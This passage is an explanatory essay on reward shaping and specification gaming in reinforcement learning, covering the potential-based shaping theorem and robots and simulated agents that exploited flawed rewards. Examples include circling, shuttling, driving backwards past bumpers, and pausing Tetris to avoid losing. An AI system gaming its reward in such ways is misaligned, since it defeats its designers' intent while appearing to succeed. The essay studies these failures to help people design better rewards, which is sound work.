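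*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) calls the points for targets a shaping reward. That term fits if the task is to finish the race and the targets are meant to encourage that. But the program received no separate reward for finishing, so, much like the Lego robot, it had only the supposedly added reward.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) provides a clearer case of shaping. A program using a version of Sarsa first had to learn to balance a simulated bicycle and then to ride it to a goal. *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* (Randløv, 1998), a Danish magazine article about the balancing part, explains that the program received the bicycle's lean, the position of the handlebars, and how fast these were changing. It chose how hard to turn the handlebars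 and whether to lean. Its only feedback was a penalty for falling over, and it fell about 500 times on average before it could keep its balance.

When training a program to ride a bicycle to a goal, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away. The bicycle rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres near its starting point. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their explanation that the reward function "actually rewarded" this behaviour. Parr's slides give a different account, in which an extra reward for balancing outweighed the reward for arriving, but the quoted passage supports the first account.

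The bicycle could earn more reward by circling than by riding to the goal because it lost no points for moving away. Suppose the reward had been one point per metre gained towards a goal a kilometre away. Riding straight there would earn 1,000 points once. On a circle of radius 20 metres, the bicycle would gain 40 metres on one half of each 126-metre lap and lose 40 on the other half, so it would earn 40 points per lap. It would reach 1,000 points after 25 laps and could then continue circling to earn more.

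### Counting gains but not losses

The same thing can happen on a very short track. Suppose a track has five cells in a row and the robot starts at a line just before the first. Each step moves it one cell forward or back. Reaching the fifth cell gives a reward of 10 and ends the run, which otherwise stops after 100 steps. Later rewards are not discounted.

The designer adds a progress reward of 1 for each cell the robot moves forward. A positive-only version ignores backward steps, and a signed version subtracts 1 for each.

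| Policy | Finish bonus alone | With positive-only progress | With signed progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive to the end | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Shuttle until time runs out | 0 | **50** | 0 |
| Shuttle, then finish on step 99 | 10 | **62** | 15 |

Under the positive-only reward, shuttling earns a point on every second step, so 100 steps earn 50. Raising the finish bonus above 45 would make driving straight to the end better than shuttling for all 100 steps, but the bonus needed grows with the time limit. With 1,000 steps, it would have to exceed 495. Even with a large enough bonus, a robot that can keep track of time does better by shuttling first and finishing at the last moment. Under the signed reward, each step back loses the point gained by a step forward, so shuttling earns nothing however long it lasts.

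Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, tested this difference in simulation. Their agent had to reach a goal on a small grid by passing through the only opening in a wall. In a second version, the wall was replaced by a strip of lava that ended the run if the agent entered it. The agent saw only nearby cells and earned at most 1 for reaching the goal. In 20 runs, half on each grid, they added a bonus for every reduction in straight-line distance to the goal, with no penalty for increases. None of the 20 agents learned the task, and their final policies looped in almost every test. Stepping back and forth between two neighbouring cells could earn a discounted total of about 2.0, twice the maximum reward for reaching the goal. When the added reward also penalised increases in distance, the agents on the wall grid reached the goal in 97% of final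 tests on average.

### The potential-based theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are always safe. (*Reward Shaping* credits Porteus with a similar result in 1975.) The designer assigns a number Φ(s), called the potential, to every state s. When the robot moves from state s to state s′, it receives its ordinary reward plus

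F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor used in the return. The theorem says that a policy is optimal with these extras exactly when it is optimal without them. This holds whatever numbers the designer picks for Φ, including silly ones. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compares the potential to a landscape laid over the states. The robot collects the discounted change in height as it moves, so climbing pays and going back down costs.

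The proof amounts to adding up the extras. Starting from state s₀, their discounted total is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contributes +γΦ(s₁) and the second −γΦ(s₁), so these terms cancel. The second bracket's +γ²Φ(s₂) cancels with a term in the third in the same way, and after T steps only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) is left. If Φ is bounded (its values stay within fixed limits) and γ is below 1, the first term shrinks towards zero as the run continues. The total therefore approaches −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the robot started.

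Every policy's return from a given start therefore changes by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Klassen points out that near-optimal policies also remain near-optimal, which matters because a real robot rarely finds the best policy.

On the five-cell track, let each cell's potential be its number, except that the fifth cell, where the run ends, has a potential of 0. Take γ = 0.9 and a robot that starts in cell 1:

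| Behaviour | Extra reward at each step | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in cell 1 for ever | −0.1 every time | −1 |
| Shuttle between cells 1 and 2 for ever | +0.8, −1.1, +0.8, −1.1, … | −1 |
| Drive to cell 4 and stay there | +0.8, +0.7, +0.6, then −0.4 every time | −1 |
| Drive to the end | +0.8, +0.7, +0.6, −4 | −1 |

The total rewards are all the same, but the early rewards differ a good deal, which is how shaping can guide a robot that has just begun to learn.

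The cancellation happens on every run, even if the robot can't tell the states apart. Khabibullaev and Dandekar use this to extend the guarantee to agents with a limited view. An overhead camera could therefore supply the potential for a robot that senses only the floor.

Wiewiora describes the result as a guarantee that no cycle of states brings a net benefit from shaping. Bahrpeyma (2026) words it more carefully in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, since single steps in a cycle can earn positive extra reward. A whole cycle can too if the potentials are negative. With a potential of −4 and γ = 0.9, leaving a state and returning two steps later earns 0.76 in extra reward. The robot gains nothing by this in the long run, because the extra rewards from that state total +4 whatever it does.

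Parr notes that people sometimes leave out the γ in the formula. Without it, the added reward is no longer guaranteed to leave the best behaviour unchanged, though on the five-cell track the resulting incentive to shuttle is weak. With future rewards still discounted at γ = 0.9, a robot that shuttles for ever would receive 1 − 0.9 + 0.81 − …, or about 0.53, from plain signed progress, while one that stayed put would receive nothing. The positive-only reward would give the shuttling robot 5.3.

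### What happens when a run ends

*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that each transition subtracts the potential that the previous one added. When a run ends, no later transition cancels the last potential. The usual remedy, which Grześ set out in 2017, is to give every state that ends a run a potential of zero. This is why the last step in the table subtracts 4 from the reward.

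Shaping can change which behaviour is best if the endings have different potentials. Suppose the five-cell track has a charging dock beside cell 2. Docking ends the run with a reward of 12, while reaching the fifth cell gives 10, so docking is better. The designer then adds a reward for signed progress, without discounting, and gives the dock a potential of 2 and the fifth cell a potential of 5. From the starting line, the total reward is now 14 for docking and 15 for driving to the end. If both endings instead have a potential of zero, the added rewards sum to zero on either route and docking is better again, 12 to 10.

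Time limits raise the same problem, because they can stop a run in any state. According to *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023), cutting exploration into episodes in this way can change the optimal policy. Discounting reduces the effect. In Khabibullaev and Dandekar's runs, which stopped after 324 steps with γ = 0.99, the leftover potential counted for only about 4% of its value.

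When a run can end in failure, setting the final potential to zero can give the agent an extra reward for failing. Khabibullaev and Dandekar's potentials rose from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal, but stepping into lava also took the agent to a potential of 0. Halfway to the goal, stepping into lava brought an extra reward of about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal brought about 0.12. The extra rewards over a whole run came to the same total either way, so ending in lava was never the best policy. Early in training, however, an agent responds to the rewards it has just received. With the wider view, 53% of early training runs ended in lava when the potential used straight-line distance, compared with 23% without shaping. A line follower whose attempts end when it loses the line could have the same problem early in training if its potential were minus the distance left.

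### In what sense is this form necessary?

Ng and colleagues also proved a kind of converse. Unless the designer knows more about the task, any change other than adding a potential-based reward or multiplying the whole reward by a positive factor may make a worse policy optimal. As Parr puts it, for every added reward that is not potential-based, there is some task in which it changes the optimal policy.

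An extra reward that isn't potential-based can still be harmless in some tasks. The forward bonus in the earlier example isn't potential-based, but it had a workable range. A designer who knows the task well can use extra rewards that would be unsafe elsewhere, but has to check them against the particular robot and track.

Designers often compromise by giving a bonus only once. If each CoastRunners target had rewarded the boat only for the first hit, circling in the lagoon would soon have stopped earning points. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that a one-time bonus for reaching a milestone prevents repeated rewards from building up but can still change which route is best. A boat might make a long detour for a target if the bonus outweighed the lost time. Bonuses given at every step are riskier because they can make it worthwhile to delay the end of a run.

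### Shaping can still slow learning down

The theorem concerns the best policy, which a robot may never find. Wiewiora showed that when a Q-learning robot keeps its values in a table, potential-based shaping rewards lead it to make exactly the same corrections as a robot that receives no shaping rewards but starts with Φ(s) added to every entry for state s. The two robots also choose actions in the same way if their choices depend only on the differences between the entries for a state, as they do under ε-greedy. The result extends to Sarsa. Shaping of this kind therefore amounts to an initial guess at how good each state is, and it can speed up or slow down learning depending on the quality of that guess.

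Khabibullaev and Dandekar found that shaping helped in one task and hurt in another. A potential based on the shortest open route to the goal sped up learning on the lava grid. On the wall grid, where the agents had a narrower view, three of ten agents with this potential never learned and went round in loops, while all ten agents without shaping succeeded. When the researchers shifted the potential to penalise standing still, two of ten agents still failed, and the researchers don't know why.

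Comparing returns can help show whether the reward or the learning is at fault, but the comparison has to use the same discounting as the learner. Without discounting, their failed runs that looped until time ran out collected total rewards of between 2.51 and 2.77, while runs that reached the goal collected between 2.11 and 2.14. The agents were learning from discounted returns, in which the added rewards nearly cancel and reaching the goal was still better, so a designer who saw only the undiscounted totals would probably blame the reward by mistake.

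### Why such shaping could not have repaired the Lego robot

Potential-based rewards preserve the ranking of policies, even if the designer wanted a different one. In the earlier example, driving back and forth averaged 1.0 per step and imperfect laps averaged 0.9. With γ = 0.99, the returns are 100 and about 90. Adding potential-based rewards subtracts the starting state's potential from both returns, so a potential of 30 reduces them to 70 and 60. The gap stays at 10 for any choice of potential, so driving back and forth still ranks above imperfect laps.

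Potential-based rewards would also preserve the tie with perfect laps, although they could affect which policy the robot learned, since they act like different starting values in its table. But if Vamplew had computed a potential on board from the four sensor states, it would have had the same value on the first straight as on the last, so it could not have encouraged the robot to move along the track.

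The forward bonus could change the ranking of behaviours because it isn't a difference of potentials. A robot that drives forward and then zig-zags back to the same spot keeps the bonus for every forward step, whereas potential-based rewards would have cancelled out, apart from the effect of discounting. Vamplew needed a reward that could overturn the original ranking, but any such reward can also favour unwanted behaviour.

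Rewarding laps has the same implication. If the path is a closed loop and the robot earns 10 for each circuit, it collects that reward on returning to where it started. Without discounting, the changes in Φ, the value assigned to each place, add up to zero over any such round trip, so no choice of Φ can produce the 10. The lap reward therefore sets a new objective, under which a robot that travels round the loop is better than one that doesn't.

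Signed progress does the same on a closed loop. On the five-cell track, it was a difference between cell numbers. On a loop of 50 cells, it adds up to 50 points per lap, even though the robot ends where it started. With a true potential, where the cells are numbered 0 to 49, the robot would gain 49 points on its way round and lose all 49 when it crossed from the last cell to the first. Shuttling still adds nothing overall under signed progress, because every cell lost cancels a cell gained. A robot that returns to its starting cell has a net gain only if it has gone all the way round.

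The designer could try to make the theorem apply to laps by including the number completed in the state. Klassen describes a similar step by Ng and colleagues, whose agent had to collect numbered flags in order on a grid. They expanded the state to record which flags the agent already had. The designer could then use a potential of 10 for each completed lap. With γ = 0.99, the robot would receive 9.9 on completing its first lap, then lose 0.1 on every later step for as long as it ran. Once discounted, those losses add up to exactly the 9.9 it received. The theorem would hold, but the robot would have no more reason to complete a lap than before.

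## What has gone wrong in other robots and cars rewarded for staying on course?

Nobody knows how often rewards like Vamplew's go wrong on real machines. Few failures on physical robots are well documented. Vamplew's is one. In another, the robot in Martínez-Tenor's enclosure kept collecting reward while its wheels slipped. Most of the other cases come from simulations, and some of the best known are anecdotes. These cases are still useful to a designer because the failures have different causes, and a repair for one does not fix another.

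### Zig-zagging along the centre line

AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, offers a small self-driving car called DeepRacer. Users train it in a simulator and can then run it on a physical track. They write their own reward functions, and AWS supplies examples. The simplest example rewards the car for being near the centre line. At each step, the car earns 1 if its distance from the line is no more than a tenth of the track's width, 0.5 if no more than a quarter, and 0.1 if no more than half. Any further away, it has probably left the track and earns 0.001.

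This reward pays in full anywhere in the middle fifth of the track, so the car can weave there without losing any reward, although a designer would expect it to drive smoothly down the middle. AWS also supplies a version meant to prevent zig-zagging, which multiplies the reward by 0.8 whenever the car steers more than 15 degrees to either side. AWS claims that a car trained this way learns to drive smoothly in the simulator and will probably do the same on a real track. The example suggests that users run into the problem, but it isn't an experiment, and AWS gives no figures for how often cars zig-zag without the penalty or how much the penalty helps.

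With the car's default settings, the penalty also misses some zig-zagging. AWS's *Action space and reward function* lists ten default actions, which combine steering angles of 0, 15 and 30 degrees with speeds of 0.4 and 0.8 metres a second. Only angles above 15 degrees reduce the reward, so a car that alternates between steering 15 degrees left and 15 degrees right still earns 1 per step as long as it stays in the middle fifth. A comment in the code advises users to adjust the threshold to their own actions. A threshold of 10 degrees would penalise this weaving, but also steering 15 degrees round an ordinary bend.

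All ten actions drive the car forward, so it can't park on the centre line or reverse along it. It can still drive slowly without losing reward, because the reward per step doesn't depend on speed. Suppose each attempt ends when the car completes a lap, and a lap takes 200 steps at the higher speed and 400 at the lower. With γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1 per step, the fast lap has a return of 86.6 and the slow one 98.2. A car that zig-zags at 20 degrees to the track also takes longer, because it drives about 6% further, which raises the return of the fast lap to 88.2. Under these assumptions, the basic reward slightly favours weaving over driving straight. If the weaving car had to steer more than 15 degrees on a tenth of its steps, AWS's penalty would cancel this advantage by reducing its return to about 86.5.

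Sekhar and colleagues allowed for this effect when they measured their simulated line follower. Each attempt ended when the robot finished a lap or lost the line, so its total reward depended partly on its speed. They therefore judged the robot mainly by its average offset from the line.

Some of their robots also oscillated, but the reward didn't cause it. The coarsest version distinguished three positions of the line and had three actions. It settled on a stable policy after only two attempts, but swung visibly from side to side because it couldn't make small corrections. Its average offset was 0.38, which gives about 0.24 per step under their reward of 1 − 2|offset|. The version with seven positions and seven actions took 65 attempts to settle, but its average offset was 0.16, which gives about 0.68. The reward therefore correctly favoured the smoother robot.

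Hand-written controllers, which have no reward to exploit, can also oscillate. In the same paper, a PID controller had an average offset of 0.22 with moderate oscillation in curves, and a simple rule-based controller had an average offset of 0.31 with large swings. Zig-zagging is therefore weak evidence of a bad reward unless someone also checks what reward smooth driving would have earned.

Cutting corners is harder to classify. Another AWS example gives the full reward anywhere between the borders, as long as all four wheels are on the track and the car isn't right at the edge. AWS intends the car to find its own best route, which could well cut the inside of a bend. That would be good driving in a time trial but a fault in a warehouse vehicle that has to stay on its line.

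### Doubling back and going round in circles

Kelcey (2016), in *learning to do laps with reinforcement learning and neural nets*, describes a failure more like the Lego robot's, in a simulated robot that was supposed to drive round a walled track. The robot had three distance sensors, pointing forward, left and right, and it could move forward or turn left or right on the spot. It earned 1 for moving forward without hitting a wall, −1 for moving forward and hitting one, and nothing for turning.

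The first neural network that Kelcey trained never turned left. Instead, the robot turned 180 degrees to the right and drove back the way it had come. Kelcey noticed that the reward allowed this because the robot earned it for any forward move, in either direction around the track. Like Vamplew's bonus, it rewarded an action, but it also included a check for collisions.

The missing reward for progress was only part of the explanation. Kelcey published counts of each action and its reward, from which average rewards can be calculated. The network that turned only right averaged about 0.55 per action. Under the same reward, a simpler learner that kept its values in a table averaged about 0.75. So did a neural network after Kelcey changed the training method to hold the network's learning targets steady for longer and replay old experiences in random order. This network turned left and right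 about equally often. Doubling back therefore earned less reward, and the first network had failed to learn the better behaviour.

The reward was still risky. On a track with one long straight and many tight bends, a robot that shuttled back and forth along the straight could spend less of its time turning than one that drove laps, and so might earn more reward. Kelcey planned to try giving reward only at particular points on the track. This would stop a robot from earning reward steadily by shuttling, provided that it couldn't collect repeatedly at the same point.

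There is also an anecdote about a simulated car that was rewarded for speed and learned to spin in circles. It doesn't include the reward formula, a description of the simulator or a training record, so we can't tell whether spinning was the best policy or just an early habit.

The story is plausible, though. Suppose a car can reach 10 metres a second on straight road but has to slow to 6 in bends, which make up half the distance. Its average speed is 7.5 metres a second. If it can hold 8 metres a second while circling in an open space, circling earns more reward. The car would then be rewarded for moving without getting anywhere, like the bicycle that rode in circles.

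*Specification Gaming Examples* includes a case with a similar outcome, documented in a published paper. A simulated running animal was supposed to maximise its forward speed but spun instead. However, the behaviour involved an arithmetic overflow in the simulator, which a real car could not exploit.

### A sensor with a blind side

After Vamplew's, the best-known story about a physical robot is about a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner. Its owner connected it to a neural network so that it could learn to move around without bumping into things. The reward encouraged speed and discouraged pressing the bumper sensors. The Roomba reportedly learned to drive backwards, because it had no bumpers at the back.

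The evidence for this is one tweet from someone who posts as Custard Smingleigh, which reached *Specification Gaming Examples* through a Tumblr blog. The entry has no video, and the tweet doesn't give the size of the penalty or the length of training. As a first-hand anecdote about a physical machine, it is better evidence than the story of the spinning car, but it has too little detail for anyone to repeat the experiment.

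The logic is sound even if the story is embellished. Suppose the robot earns 1 point for each second at full speed, loses 10 for each bumper press, and hits something every 20 seconds whichever way it drives. It averages 0.5 points per second driving forward, but 1 driving backward because those collisions don't register. A designer who sees the robot crashing might raise the penalty to 100. Driving forward would then average −4 while driving backward would still average 1, so the larger penalty would strengthen the incentive to reverse.

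The designer has to fix the problem by changing the robot's sensors or actions. They could remove the reverse command, put a touch sensor on the back, or use a sensor that responds to impacts from any side. *Problem and Setup*, a project page on Hackaday.io, describes a robot that detected collisions with an accelerometer, which measures sudden changes in motion.

A robot can also make its own sensors less reliable by the way it moves. In *BricksRL*, Dittert, Moens and De Fabritiis (2024) trained a two-wheeled Lego robot to get as far from a wall as possible, measuring the distance with an ultrasonic sensor. One of their three learning algorithms produced movements so large that the robot accelerated hard and tilted. This made the readings noisy and sometimes ended the run abruptly. Nothing suggests that the robot gained reward this way, but with a different reward, tilting the sensor to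 get a better reading could have increased it.

### Penalties that make stopping attractive

The robot in *Problem and Setup* received a penalty for each collision and no reward for driving. Its designer expected it to learn to drive for as long as possible without hitting an obstacle. But a robot that never moved would also avoid every penalty, and its return of zero would be the highest possible. This robot could not stand still because it drove at a low fixed speed.

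Adding a reward for driving doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Suppose each step of driving earns r, and each step carries a probability p of a crash that costs c. Driving beats standing still only if

r > pc

With r = 0.1 and c = 10, the robot has to crash less than once in 100 steps to earn more than it loses. A trained robot might manage that easily, but one that is still learning and crashes once in 20 steps loses an average of 0.4 per step. It may learn to stop before it learns to steer, and once it stops, it gets no more practice at steering.

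None of the robots described here is known to have failed in this way. The clearest case of the same incentive is a program that played old video games and paused Tetris indefinitely to avoid losing, according to *Specification Gaming Examples*. Robot designers often avoid the problem, without mentioning it, by giving the robot no way to stop. If a user added a stop action to DeepRacer, a reward that has worked well could make parking on the centre line the best policy.

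### Robots that learned as intended

Many robots with simple rewards do learn what their designers wanted. The seven-position robot of Sekhar and colleagues followed a circular track in every test, an oval in 95% of tests and a figure of eight in 93%, taking between 32 and 36 seconds. These results come from simulation, and for each version the group presented the best of ten training sessions. The paper is also loosely edited, and its section on the nine-position version opens with a paragraph copied from the seven-position section. The figures are reasonable evidence that the reward can work, but they don't show how reliably.

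Physical robots have succeeded too. In *Adaptive robot learning in a non-stationary environment*, Främling trained a Lego Mindstorms robot to drive to a lamp about 110 centimetres away. Its reward was the reading of a forward-facing light sensor after each action, and an attempt succeeded when the reading reached 80 out of 100. The sensor was noisy, with 150 readings under the same light averaging 60 but ranging from about 52 to 65. The robot still learned to reach the lamp, and the number of steps it needed generally fell over ten attempts.

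Främling's reward had an advantage over Vamplew's, because the light reading rises as the robot approaches its goal. The robot also learned to predict only the next reading, without adding up later ones, which removed another possible loophole. A robot that maximised the sum of its readings might have done better by staying just short of the lamp and collecting 79 at every step than by reaching 80 and ending the attempt.

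In one test, Främling simulated a fault by cutting the left-hand light reading to a tenth of its value after three attempts. The robot drove in circles to the right or hit things for a while before it adapted. Someone who saw only the circles might have blamed the reward, although it hadn't changed.

Dittert and colleagues gave their wall-avoiding robot 1 point for each step that increased its measured distance from the wall, −1 for each step that decreased it and 0 for each step that left it unchanged. All three algorithms learned the task in 40 attempts, which took about 15 minutes, and averaged between 7.6 and 9.0 points. Random movement averaged −0.5.

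Even this reward didn't quite match the task of getting as far away as possible. A step that gained a millimetre earned as much as one that gained ten centimetres, and reaching two metres ended the run. The algorithm that got furthest from the wall had the lowest average score of the three, 7.64. The algorithm with the highest score, 8.96, used smaller movements and covered less distance. Its steadier driving explains some of the difference, because it avoided the abrupt endings, and the scores varied enough between tests that the ranking could be chance. Still, anyone who chose an algorithm by its reward would have passed over the one that got furthest from the wall.

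In 2018, Kendall and colleagues trained a real car to follow a lane, rewarding it for the distance it drove before the safety driver intervened. A car that stands still earns nothing. The driver can also react to misbehaviour nobody anticipated, which a floor sensor or bumper can't do. However, a person has to watch all of the training, and the quality of the reward depends on that person's judgement.

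### How common are these failures?

The table sets the cases that went wrong beside the evidence for each.

| Machine | Main source of reward | Unwanted behaviour | Setting | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vamplew's Lego robot | Staying on the path | Drove back and forth | Physical | Refereed paper, with details from later accounts |
| Martínez-Tenor's Lego robot | Forward rotation of both wheels | Kept its wheels slipping against an obstacle | Physical | Preliminary tests described in a paper |
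| Roomba | Speed without bumper presses | Drove backwards | Physical | One tweet |
| DeepRacer | Closeness to the centre line | Zig-zagged | Simulated and physical | Amazon's advice, without data |
| Kelcey's robot | Forward moves without a collision | Doubled back | Simulated | First-hand report with counts |
| Car that spun in circles | Speed | Never got anywhere | Simulated | Anecdote |

Only the first two rows are documented failures on a physical robot. *Specification Gaming Examples* adds little on this point because, of its roughly 60 entries, only Vamplew's robot and the Roomba are clearly physical vehicles.

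DeepMind nevertheless called such behaviours "common". They may well be, but we can't tell from the list, because it leaves out the rewards that worked. The failure rate would be 10% if the 60 examples came from 600 attempts to design a reward, but only 0.1% if they came from 60,000.

Collections of these failures are also unrepresentative, because some cases are more likely to be reported than others. People pass on the story of a robot vacuum cleaner that drives backwards because it is funny and easy to describe. Papers tend to underreport failures, because researchers usually publish the reward that worked and may leave out the earlier ones. Martínez-Tenor's group did mention the slipping wheels, but they could easily have published only the corrected reward.

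Suppose 200 teams each design a reward for a line follower, and 60 of the first drafts produce unwanted behaviour. Fifty of those teams fix the reward during early tests and leave the problem out of their papers. Someone who reads all 200 papers would find ten failures and conclude that 5% of rewards go wrong, although 30% of the first drafts did. A collection of striking cases would include the same ten failures and none of the successes.

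Successful robots don't show how common failure is either. Främling's lamp seeker, the wall-avoiding robot, Kendall's car and the line follower that Saadatmand's group tested on a real track are all physical machines that learned broadly as intended. Even if these four were a random sample of all such projects, their success would be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true failure rate as high as 53%. They aren't a random sample, because each comes from a team that had a working robot to write about.

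Published reports of reward failures in physical robots may also be rare because researchers seldom train physical robots. Främling noted that most experimental work on reinforcement learning used simulations, because real robots are difficult to work with. Training them is also slow. A four-legged Lego robot trained by Dittert and colleagues took about 70 minutes to make 75 attempts at walking, while two of their three algorithms completed as many in simulation in one to three minutes. A simulated robot can therefore try far more behaviours in the same time, including unwanted ones. Someone is also usually standing next to a physical robot and can stop it when it does something odd, before it has fully learned the behaviour.

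Any estimate of the rate would also need a rule for deciding which failures the reward caused. In another of Dittert's experiments, a Lego arm used a camera to help it reach a target. One algorithm succeeded in 8% of tests, compared with 40% for random movement. The other two succeeded in 68% with the same reward, so the first result looks like a failure of learning rather than of the reward. Counting failures like this would make faulty rewards seem more common than they are.

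A robotics course could easily estimate how often a first reward leads to unexpected behaviour. Before training began, each student would write down their first reward and the behaviour they expected from it. The teacher would then record what every robot did, including those that behaved as expected. The result would apply only to beginners with simple robots, but it would be based on a known number of attempts.

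## How should a line-following reward be designed and tested?

A line follower is meant to travel along the path, so the obvious quantity to reward is distance gained along it. Knox and colleagues condense the advice of two standard textbooks into "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them". Staying on the line and driving forward are ways of achieving progress, and a designer who rewards them directly has to make sure that no unwanted behaviour earns the same rewards. Rewarding progress avoids this problem only if the robot can measure progress, and the easy ways of measuring it also have loopholes.

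### Measuring progress along the path

The cheapest method is to count wheel rotations. The program averages the travel of the two wheels, adding when they roll forward and subtracting when they roll back. Vamplew's robot would have earned nothing from its zig-zag under this reward, because its backward travel would have cancelled its forward travel. Slipping wheels would still earn reward, as they did in Martínez-Tenor's enclosure. A bigger problem is that wheel counts measure how far the robot has driven but not where. The robot could drive to the end of a straight, turn round and drive back, earning reward both ways.

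Suppose a robot moves 2 centimetres with each forward step and turns 23 degrees on the spot with each turning step. Its line sensor sits midway between the wheels, so it stays over the tape while the robot turns. Out of every 100 steps, the lap policy drives forward on 70, and 10 of those overshoot a curve. A straight takes 25 forward steps, and turning round takes 8 turning steps. The table gives the average reward per step under four reward functions, the last three in centimetres.

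| Policy | On the line | Wheel count | Wheel count on the line only | Signed distance along the path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laps | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.2 | **1.2** |
| Turn left and right on the spot | **1.0** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Drive along a straight, turn round, drive back | **1.0** | 1.5 | **1.5** | 0 |
| Drive across the bare floor | 0 | **2.0** | 0 | 0 |

Only signed distance along the path makes laps earn the most of the four behaviours. Counting wheel travel only while the robot is on the line stops it from racing across the floor, but driving back and forth on a straight still earns more than cornering. The program could estimate the robot's heading from the difference in wheel travel and subtract the distance driven on the way back. But a robot doing laps of an oval also faces the opposite way on the far side, so the program would need a map of the track to tell laps from driving back and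 forth.

Checkpoints avoid this problem. The designer sticks strips of coloured tape across the path, and the robot reads them with a colour sensor. Three colours in a repeating order, such as red, green and blue, show which way the robot is travelling. With only one colour, the robot could cross the same strip repeatedly, and with two alternating colours, shuttling between neighbouring strips gives the same sequence as doing laps. The program adds 1 for the next colour in the order, subtracts 1 for the previous colour and gives nothing for the same colour twice in a row. On a closed loop, the number of strips must be a multiple of three, or the order breaks where the loop closes.

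The subtraction is essential. If the program rewarded the next colour and ignored the others, then after a robot crossed a red strip, the next reward would be for green. The robot could reverse past the blue strip behind it to the green one before that, then drive forward over blue and red again. It would earn three rewards for every four gaps travelled, compared with four for a robot that carries on round the track, but it might never have to take a curve.

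Strips can fail in other ways. If the robot misses the green strip and goes from red to blue, the program subtracts 1 when it should have added 2, so a robot that misses strips at speed may learn to drive slowly. Where two parts of the track lie close together, the robot might collect rewards by circling across the floor over one strip of each colour. The program can prevent this by counting a strip only if the robot has stayed on the line since the last one. Widely spaced strips also bring back the problem of delayed rewards. The lap policy gains 1.2 centimetres of path per step, so a gap of 50 centimetres takes it about 42 steps, and a γ of 0.9 would shrink the next reward to about 1% of its value. With a gap of 10 centimetres, the reward would keep just over 40% of its value.

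A reward that measures progress accurately may still not match what the designer wants. Knox and colleagues considered rewarding a self-driving car for the fraction of its route covered at each step, which adds up to 1 over a completed trip. A car that always stopped halfway would earn the same average reward as one that completed half its trips and never set out on the others. The researchers would rather use a service that cancels half the time than one that always drops them halfway. A warehouse robot rewarded this way could also earn credit for trips that all stall at the same difficult curve, so its designer might add a reward for finishing.

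### Ending the attempt and restricting the actions

When the reward measures signed progress, ending the attempt when the robot loses the line no longer discourages it from taking curves, because shuttling back and forth on the straight earns nothing. If the curves are a metre apart and the robot loses the line at one curve in ten, it covers 10 metres on average before the attempt ends, so it earns much more by taking the curves.

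An extra penalty for losing the line can undo this. At 1 point per metre, a penalty of 10 would leave that robot with nothing on average, so it would do just as well to stay on the straight. A beginner that loses the line at every second curve covers only 2 metres on average, so with any penalty above 2 it would score better by staying on the straight. Designers also use a small penalty for every step to encourage speed, but a robot that loses more per step than it gains can then reduce its losses by driving off the line at once.

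The rule also needs a sensor that can detect a lost line. The $28.50 robot's two sensors are both over white floor when it is centred, just as they are when it has lost the line, so it would need a third sensor in the middle.

Another remedy is to remove the moves that make reversing possible, for instance by having each turn run one wheel forward and stop the other. This requires no sensor, but the robot can still turn round and drive the other way, and it can no longer back up after overshooting a curve. Banning particular sequences in software is weaker, because a ban that catches only the exact zig-zag of alternating left and right turns would still allow two lefts followed by two rights, which also moved a robot like Vamplew's backwards.

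Hard constraints replace penalties with rules that the robot can't trade against reward. Suppose the robot earns 40 points of progress for following a hairpin bend over 40 steps, but can cut across its mouth in 5 steps at a penalty of 1 point each. The shortcut loses 5 points but saves 35 steps, in which the robot can earn 35 more. A larger penalty would discourage the shortcut but also punish ordinary overshooting. A hard constraint would end the attempt or give no credit for progress gained off the line.

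The designer could also have a hand-written controller take over whenever the robot strays too far from the line. The robot might then learn to rush into curves and rely on the controller to bring it back, unless it received no reward while the controller was steering.

### Making completion the only source of reward

Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, combined several of these remedies in a reward for simulated cars in city traffic:

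r = RC × p₁ × p₂ × … − T

RC is the percentage of the route that the car completes during the step. Each p is 1 while the car obeys a rule and falls towards 0 when it doesn't. For example, driving on the pavement makes one p 0, and drifting from the centre of the lane gradually reduces another. A collision, a red-light violation or leaving the road ends the attempt. T is a penalty of 1 if the attempt ends in a collision or red-light violation, and 0 otherwise. This penalty is small compared with the 100 points available for the route because, as Jaeger and colleagues point out, a large one would punish an untrained car for starting to drive.

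Because the factors multiply progress, a stationary car earns nothing, even if it is perfectly centred in its lane. The researchers compared this with the reward of an earlier system, Roach, which adds together separate terms for speed, position and orientation. Roach's reward gives a car the full speed term for standing at a red light. Lights in the simulator stay red for a long time and green only briefly, so some cars learned to sit through the green and wait for the next red. Many later stopped doing this, but they still slowed down as they approached green lights. The researchers' own reward is limited to 100 points in total, so a car cannot keep collecting reward in this way.

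The two rewards were much closer in a direct comparison than the final results suggest. Cars were given a driving score out of 100, which combines route completion with deductions for infractions. When the learning algorithm processed its experience in batches of 256 steps, Roach's reward led to a score of 34 and the simpler one to 21. With batches of 1,024 steps, the scores were 2 and 38. With each reward at its better batch size, the simpler one therefore led by only 4 points. Many cars trained on Roach's reward in the larger batches got stuck standing still, which earned them reward for good position and orientation.

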